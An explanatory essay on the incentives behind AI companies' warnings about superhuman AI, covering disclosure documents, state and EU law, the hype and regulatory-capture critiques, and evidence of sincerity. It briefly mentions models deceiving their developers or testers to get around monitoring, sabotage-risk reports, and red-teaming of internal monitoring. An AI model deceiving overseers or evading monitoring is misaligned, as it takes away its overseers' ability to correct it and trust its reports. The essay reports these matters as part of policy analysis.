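# How incentives shape what AI developers say about the risks of superhuman AI

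## The documents in which AI companies describe future dangers

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sell access to their models and also publish many of the most widely read warnings about what later models might do. In May 2023 the heads of all three signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies continued to develop more capable models. It is unusual for a company to warn the public that a product it is still developing could kill people. Tobacco and asbestos companies mostly kept quiet when they learned that their products did. Some readers think the AI companies exaggerate the danger for gain, others think the warnings are sincere,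 and still others suspect that the companies know of worse dangers than they admit.

Much of what the companies warn about does not exist yet. Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims or behaving in ways its developer did not intend. It can be as minor as a chatbot flattering its user, but the fear is that nobody could correct it in a superhuman system. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which could leave people less time to find and fix misalignment. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for advanced models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, defines "loss of control" as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a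 model. It lists misalignment and self-improvement among the possible causes. Misuse is a separate danger that does not require misalignment, as when a terrorist asks a model for help culturing a pathogen and the model complies.

A company overstates a danger when it describes the danger as greater than its evidence supports, and understates it when it describes the danger as smaller. It can do both in the same week, for instance by exaggerating what AI will do in ten years while leaving out what its newest model did in testing last month.

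### Six kinds of document

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, abilities, failures and safeguards. It grew out of the model card, a short note on a model's purpose and proper use that researchers proposed in 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox et al., 2025) credits Meta with formalising the wider format, on the argument that risk arises from the whole product, not just the model. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards, Google preferred model cards, and Microsoft wrote similar documents called "transparency notes". There was no standard for content or layout, so readers could not easily compare one company's card with another's.

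In a risk report, a developer argues for its judgement of how likely its models are to cause severe harm. The argument can be wrong even if every test result in it is right. Outsiders see little of the evidence unless the developer gives them access, as Anthropic did for a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received existing internal documents and asked the company written and spoken questions. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new weaknesses.

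A safety framework is a standing policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. It amounts to a set of conditional promises (if a model can do this, the company will first do that), which the company can rewrite.

Chief executives write essays, which have no set form and reach far more people than a system card. Most of the long-range claims about superhuman AI are in these essays, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Executives also testify before legislatures and sign open statements. Knowingly lying to a congressional committee is a federal crime, but a prosecutor would struggle to convict anyone over a prediction.

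The newest of these documents is the prospectus, or Form S-1, which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published one in October 2026. A prospectus contains passages called risk factors, which warn investors of things that could harm the business. The company's lawyers draft them with a future lawsuit in mind.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Who can check it | What a false statement costs |
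|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Research and safety staff | Researchers, journalists, large customers, regulators | Anyone, for the released model's behaviour; invited testers for the rest | State fines in the US; EU fines for misleading the regulator |
| Risk report | Safety staff | Specialists, regulators | Reviewers whom the company invites | The same fines |
| Safety framework | Safety and policy staff, with leaders' approval | Regulators, researchers | Employees; in Illinois, auditors from 2028 | The same fines, which also cover breaking the framework |
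| Executive essay | The chief executive | The public, politicians, recruits | Hardly anyone, until events settle the forecast | Mostly reputation |
| Testimony or open statement | Executives, with lawyers and policy staff | Legislators, the press | Legislators, by questions and subpoenas | Prosecution for knowing lies to Congress; otherwise reputation |
| Prospectus | Managers, lawyers, banks | Investors, the securities regulator | The regulator's staff, the banks, later the courts | Damages to people who bought shares; prosecution if wilful |

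Checking is the weak point in most of these rows. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, which seldom reveal whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that give assessors access to their files usually do so under private contracts, and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is made public. The paper sorts possible audits into four levels of assurance, and only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The best practice of January 2026 reached the bottom level, and the upper two were not yet feasible. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more auditing. Their recommendations should therefore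 be read with some care, but companies still control access to the files.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Companies began publishing system cards and safety frameworks voluntarily. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made such disclosures mandatory for large developers. The governor approved it on September 29, 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. The act covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this material meets the requirement, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the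 act in a database of AI laws. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, through help with weapons, serious crimes that a model commits unsupervised, or a model's escape from control.

The same act bars every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models. On its face, the ban covers a company that invents a danger to impress investors as well as one that hides a danger to reassure them. It is not limited to official filings, so it could also apply to a company blog post or interview.

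The rule covers only statements about the developer's own frontier models, though, and the act defines a frontier model in the past tense, as one that "was trained" with a certain amount of computing power. A forecast about superhuman AI in general, or about a system still being planned, is probably not covered. The act also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, only large developers face penalties, and the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in that group and trivial for the biggest. The bill was stricter before amendments that, according to a California Legislature analysis, added the good-faith exemption, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and took risk assessments of internally used models out of public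 view.

The change on internal models matters for recursive self-improvement because a model that does AI research inside the company can shape its successors before any customer sees it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the state's public records law does not apply to those summaries. Charnock and colleagues add that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal models.

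New York and Illinois have copied California's ban on false statements almost word for word. Both laws will take effect on January 1, 2027 (for New York's date, see the state code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote that act, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which bears directly on misalignment. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

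Illinois has the same fines and the same 72-hour deadline, and adds an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, large developers must publish a framework from January 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted material, can have no financial interest in the company, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the first in any state. The auditor must review the requirements of the section that bans false statements, so the audit ought to cover what the company has told the public about catastrophic risk, though nobody will know until 2028 how auditors interpret this.

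AI companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must tell the regulator much more than they tell the public. The code is voluntary, but it is one way to meet binding duties in the AI Act, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing it brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. A signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, with no redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones. In its framework, the company must estimate when it expects to build a model in a higher risk tier. It only has to publish a summary,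 and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets fines under the AI Act of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million. The fines apply to negligent as well as intentional breaches, including supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information, so a company can be fined for what it leaves out of an answer. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that enforcement would start in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

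Securities law is much older than the state acts and is not specific to AI, but it can cost a company far more. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, which is mainly the prospectus, contained a material untruth or left out a material fact that it needed to include. They do not have to prove intent to deceive. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully, but the company has almost no defence. The main rule for essays and interviews is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, which requires intent or recklessness. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach the rule's ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth can.

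Damages in these cases depend on how much investors lost on their shares, and investors seldom lose money because a company overstated its risks. Overstating them therefore costs a company almost nothing, while understating them is expensive, so lawyers fill a prospectus with every danger they can think of. But a risk factor can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on that ground.

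Bans on false statements may not make anyone more candid. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, suggested that the safest course for a company under the California act is to avoid discussing AI risk in interviews and posts. That worry looks overdone for now, since the act caps penalties at $1 million and exempts statements made in good faith. But the logic is sound, because silence never breaks the ban, and only the compulsory summaries stop a large developer from saying nothing at all.

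### Which way the incentives push

A company's incentives depend on the kind of danger it describes. A warning that a model can find software flaws that experts missed also advertises the model to customers and suggests to investors that the technology will be worth a lot of money. A warning that the model ignores instructions or deceives its overseers does neither, because a bank or hospital has little use for such a product and an investor may read the warning as a forecast of lawsuits, delays or a government ban. Customers and investors therefore give a company reasons to overstate what its models can do and to understate how poorly it controls them, unless it can add that it caught and fixed the problem.

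Regulation can give a company reason to warn about AI in general but not about its own models. Warnings of catastrophe could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they should restrain, for example by requiring a licence that start-ups cannot afford. The state laws offer little evidence of this so far, because their thresholds for computing power and revenue exempt small firms and put the cost on the leading companies. But a company that admits dangers in its own models draws regulators' attention to itself. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees argued in an open letter, quoted in a California State Assembly bill analysis, that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they know. On this reasoning, companies would stress the dangers of AI in general and play down those of the models they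 sell.

Legal liability gives AI companies reasons to write both less and more about danger. If a model causes harm, a system card that described the danger helps the injured party prove that the company foresaw it. But a customer who received a clear warning has a weaker complaint, and cautionary language helps protect a listed company's forecasts from shareholder suits, although the statutory protection does not cover an initial public offering. A lawyer's natural compromise is a broad warning that makes no specific admission.

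Competition mostly gives AI companies a reason to stay silent. Charnock and colleagues note that details of internal models can reveal a company's research strategy, or a new training run long before release. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could also push competitors to speed up their own research. But a company that justifies its work by arguing that less careful people would otherwise build superhuman AI first has a reason to stress how badly that would turn out.

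Concern for reputation could make companies either more or less open about risks. Openness can earn the trust of governments and the public, and companies may compete to look "best in class" on safety, but admitting that models work with little human oversight could bring bad publicity. Researchers who worry about AI are among the people these companies want to hire, and playing down the danger would put them off. Emphasizing it too much would also deter recruits, since someone convinced that the product will probably kill everyone may decline to help build it. Over a long enough period, false alarms and hidden incidents should both damage a company's reputation, but a forecast about superhuman AI may take so many years to settle that whoever made it never faces consequences for being wrong.

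Many of the people who write system cards and risk reports own shares in their company. A safety researcher whose finding would delay a release therefore has a financial reason not to press it, especially just before a stock-market listing. The shares also gain value if the market believes that superhuman AI is close, so the researcher has no financial reason to tone down that claim. Whistleblower provisions in California and Illinois partly offset the pressure to stay silent. They protect employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the authorities or their superiors, but not to the press. California's bill originally protected contractors too, but the amendments that softened the penalties removed them. Contractors seldom hold shares, so they would have had less of a conflict of interest.

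## The case that warnings are exaggerated for gain

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, knew many of the people who signed the extinction statement of May 2023 and thought most of them were sincerely worried. In an Undark essay that year, he still asked "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and answered that it would suit the industry for the public to be preoccupied with extinction. This version of the charge of exaggeration is hard to dismiss because it does not require anyone to lie. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's first deep-learning team, explains how people can drift into overstatement. Someone makes a mild remark about danger, gets attention and praise for it, makes a stronger remark, and then feels bound to stay consistent. A company whose staff all fear AI could overstate the danger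 in the same way if investors and journalists kept rewarding more frightening claims.

Critics describe four ways in which the frightening version pays.

### Danger as a selling point

In Ng's version of the argument, warnings attract investors by implying that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot of money. In Calo's version, they attract customers. Few managers want software that might kill them, but many fear that a competitor will adopt a powerful technology first. Similarly, a government may take a warning about extinction as a reason to build AI before China does. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and thinks it has worked brilliantly, at the expense of some of the industries that AI threatens to disrupt.

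In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its skill at hacking, much as OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019. Several critics saw the decision as advertising. In the interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security researcher Schneier (2026) said that the model might not be as big an advance as people thought, and that many smaller models were just as capable. Newport went further in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* and proposed discounting AI companies' own claims almost entirely. That seems too sweeping, because it would also mean discounting admissions that a model deceived its testers, which do nothing to sell the model.

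Fear may also reduce a company's sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that AI is unpopular and called this a serious problem (quoted in Willison, 2026). He mostly blamed long-standing distrust of companies and governments rather than the warnings. Even if the warnings do put the public off, a company that sells mainly to other businesses could still gain overall if the warnings impress those buyers.

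### Restricted access and high prices

Calling its model dangerous gives a company a respectable reason to restrict who can use it, and scarcity helps keep the price up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the Core Memory podcast that covered Mythos. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers, and had itself cited danger when it held back GPT-2.

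In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker made a broader accusation, that Anthropic wanted a future in which only it and the US government decided who could use very powerful AI. According to Fortune (2026), he inferred this after hearing from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". That story is second-hand. Anthropic's position on open models, which anyone can download and run, is better evidence. Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting such models in July 2026 and Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three companies still depend on. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and described less capable open models as "a public good". Free models undercut paid ones, so Anthropic had a commercial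 reason not to sign. But someone who sincerely feared misuse would also hesitate, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

The evidence on price is mixed. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic gave the organisations testing Mythos $100 million in usage credits and donated another $4 million to open-source security. A company trying to maximise immediate revenue would not do that. But software companies also give out free credits to win customers, and these credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value.

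### Distraction from present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Experts for Meta and YouTube were still arguing in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. AI executives instead say their tools could one day wipe out civilisation. Kayser-Bril, who writes for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, says even the nuclear industry never tried that.

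The supposed gain is that warnings of extinction make discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information look small, and make the companies look like the only ones able to control what they have built. Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. Government documents from the US in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement, praised voluntary American rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. This sequence fits the theory but does not establish it, because ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and companies facing a costly law would have lobbied against it anyway.

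Calo explains that the swap would be attractive because fixing biased or error-prone products takes staff and money, while "mitigating the risk of extinction" might amount to some white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of current harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. When Anthropic loosened a core safety commitment in February 2026, she said that it was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fire?* summarises her contribution to a November 2026 WIRED article, in which she separated real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and recommended established methods of risk assessment.

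Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from two premises. One is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

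The other premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harms of present AI. Swoboda and colleagues find both premises largely unsupported. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The paper is therefore not neutral, but its objections are specific enough to judge.

The best objections to this case concern cause and effect. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry more simply than the idea that warnings attracted investors. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, but by playing risks down, so AI executives' influence probably comes from their wealth and not from talk of extinction. Using extinction as a diversion would also be risky, because frightened politicians might regulate today's products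 as well.

Their evidence on what companies and politicians talk about is weaker. To show that companies attend to present harms, they cite Google's chief executive, who called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who complained that OpenAI's contracts stopped staff from warning regulators, which they take to mean that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company can stop employees from discussing specific problems while its chief executive gives speeches about extinction. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. A year later he signed SB 53, which deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk, so the example no longer helps them much.

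Swoboda and colleagues argue that concern about one danger does not always reduce concern about another. They concede that some trade-offs exist, since cleaning biased text out of training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction. Calo thinks the trade-off is larger because "money and attention are finite", and notes that the extinction statement itself called for "priority".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this dispute in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short summaries on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT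 had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

The existential headlines raised fears of existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. The p-values, adjusted for the number of tests, estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

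| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger June study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. These results are fairly good evidence against the idea that frightening stories about the future make people forget present harms.

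The study is much weaker evidence about institutions. Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, but a legislature has limited time to address them. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with three years of news coverage. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

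Another survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Warning of extinction would therefore suit a company that wanted to look responsible without provoking a mass movement. But it would be a poor way to get voters to demand new laws, so a company that wanted such laws would have to frighten legislators directly.

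### Rules that small firms cannot afford

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance had earlier suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. Ng says companies training large models have pushed governments to burden developers of open models.

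The mechanism is easiest to see in a licensing or certification scheme. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

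Some of these critics have interests of their own. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* notes that Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make money from start-ups. Ng says openly that he is strongly attached to open source. AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute work on present harms and would gain attention, and perhaps funding, if the public worried less about extinction. These interests don't make the critics wrong, but it would be odd to discount Amodei's warnings for self-interest and accept Sacks's complaints at face value.

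California's SB 53 counts against Sacks's charge. According to 404 Media, Amodei replied to him that Anthropic had not supported the bill until it exempted all but the biggest labs. A company trying to crush small competitors would have wanted the bill to cover them. A critic could answer that the rules would still apply to any start-up that grew large enough to be a threat, but by then it could afford to write a safety framework.

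The critics also disagree about what alarm achieves. Kayser-Bril thinks it led to softer rules, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly argues that executives who call AI dangerous help to hold off regulators. Sacks thinks it produced too many rules. Both views could be right if alarm weakened EU law and strengthened California's, but then a company could not be very confident of which effect its warnings would have. Alarm has not persuaded Washington so far. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks in September 2026 as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's latest proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

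### Predictions that can be checked

Ng admits that any one person's motives are hard to guess. Companies' behavior is easier to observe, and each mechanism implies something about it. If companies warn of danger mainly to sell their models, independent testers should keep finding that the models are less capable than announced, and frightening announcements should cluster around product launches and fundraising. Sales figures would be weaker evidence, because customers also buy models that are as capable as advertised.

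A model with adequate safeguards and no equivalent from a competitor would help test the charge as it applies to restricted access. Safety would no longer justify keeping customers out, but profit still might. The charge would look weaker if the company then opened access, and stronger if it kept the model scarce and expensive.

The distraction argument has failed one test as a claim about public opinion. To test it on institutions, researchers could count the hearings, enforcement actions and research grants concerned with present harms before and after May 2023. They would have trouble isolating the cause of any change, since ChatGPT had come out only six months earlier and changed the debate.

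Regulatory capture is the easiest of the four to check, because bills, amendments and lobbying records are public. If it is happening, the largest developers should support rules that burden small firms most, and oppose exemptions for them. Anthropic did the opposite on SB 53. But a federal certification scheme could cost a small developer far more than California's disclosure rules do. If the big companies lobbied for one without an exemption for small firms, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

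## The case that warnings are sincere

The fear that machines could escape human control is decades older than the companies that now warn about it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea goes back to Alan Turing in 1951 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). In January 2015 Stephen Hawking signed an open letter calling for research on how to avoid building AI that people could not control. OpenAI started that December, and Anthropic in 2021.

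David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told the same committee that he already feared extinction in 2012. For most of his career, Krueger said, the subject was taboo, and researchers worried that raising it would damage their careers. Those who raised it anyway took that risk without having a product to promote.

Luc Thériault, a member of the committee, asked what to make of companies that warn about their own products and keep developing them. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, replied that no industry had ever done this before. Companies that sell burglar alarms profit from warning people about burglars, whereas AI companies are warning people about their own products. AI companies come closer to the alarm seller when they argue that a careless competitor would build something worse. Krueger called the theory that extinction warnings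 are a corporate PR stunt "demonstrably false", since the concern goes back decades. He allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product, and that they want to make a lot of money, but he thought most were desperate because they were a few years from building something that scared them.

"Demonstrably" is too strong, because a company can exploit a fear it did not invent. Some of the early worriers also went on to found or fund the companies. Elon Musk signed the 2015 letter and then co-founded OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge University centre on extinction risks in 2012, became an early investor in Anthropic. This history is evidence that the warnings are sincere, since few people would spend years on an unfashionable worry to sell a product that did not yet exist. But the overlap also means that the companies' warnings do not independently confirm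 the older ones.

Some recent warnings are hard to explain as marketing. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* covers a statement by more than 2,000 people, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, urging a ban on developing superintelligence. A ban would wreck the plans of the companies that supposedly benefit from the fear. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of not acting responsibly, so he had little reason to help his former employer advertise. He still said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

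### Which executives warn and which dismiss

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed statements by executives of the richest technology companies. He found that Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. If talk of extinction were good for business, we would expect these companies to be among those promoting it most.

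| Executive | Company's stake in AI | Position on extreme danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build frontier models | AI could cause human extinction |
| Elon Musk | Founded xAI, another developer | Has warned of extinction for over a decade |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Sells AI software; large investor in OpenAI | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving (2023) |
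| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Builds its own models | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | Rents out computing power; large investor in Anthropic | The idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" (2018) |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Sells chips to most developers | Has never worried about the technology (2023) |
| Tim Cook, Apple | Sells devices that use AI | Called for regulation, but did not answer a question about extinction (2023) |
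| Sundar Pichai, Google | Owns Google DeepMind | Humanity could at some point lose control of the technology (2023) |

Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. If Metz's account is right, this is better evidence than any of the public quotations, because Zuckerberg was speaking privately and plainly thought that fear was bad for business.

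The split remained in September 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, lists Amodei and Altman as supporters of slower, coordinated development. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's view that each company should ensure its own technology is safe. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expected market forces to push companies to do so. Huang went furthest, putting the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero and saying that people who warned of it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*).

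Lovely's comparison is good evidence against the idea that the whole technology industry is behind the warnings, but weaker evidence about the companies that do warn, because their incentives are different. A start-up that needs billions of dollars from investors gains more than Apple does from seeming to hold the most important technology in history, and Microsoft and Amazon can profit from excitement about OpenAI and Anthropic without issuing warnings themselves. Meta fits this explanation less well, because it competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic and could have copied their warnings if it thought they attracted customers.

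People who dismiss the warnings have incentives too. Nvidia makes more money when developers buy more chips, so Huang has at least as much reason to play down the danger as Amodei has to play it up.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, company executives and university scientists issued a joint warning. Krueger had proposed a single sentence that people with different views could sign. In 22 words, the signatories urged the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, together with dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability or date, and did not say how extinction would happen or what governments should do.

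Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was deliberately kept to one sentence. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and thought that a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message. The organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed it. More than 350 people had signed by the time of release. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private.

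Of the first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, 20 belonged to people at companies that build AI models, and most of the rest were academics. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. University signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact and that Meta's leaders had not signed. CIO Dive noted that no one from Amazon had signed either.

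The same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that people using AI recklessly or maliciously would cause harm well before a rogue machine could. They said that industry leaders who thought current models or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. They suspected that most signatories thought the danger was some way off, in which case more urgent harms deserved priority. They also distrusted leaders who wanted to profit from a dangerous technology and "be trusted as the firefighters".

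Journalists were suspicious of the motives behind the warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes the paper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy. It also cites the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called the Center's funding opaque and speculated about a link to executives' calls for regulation. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* makes a milder charge, that the company leaders who signed may not have been consciously trying to block competition but could hardly be upset if that happened.

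The most awkward comment came from a signatory, Schneier, the security researcher who later questioned the fuss over Mythos. Two days after the release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI threatened humanity with extinction at all. He explained that he had read the sentence as a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered serious but no reason to panic, and concluded that he should stop signing group statements. Nobody knows how many other signatories read the sentence his way.

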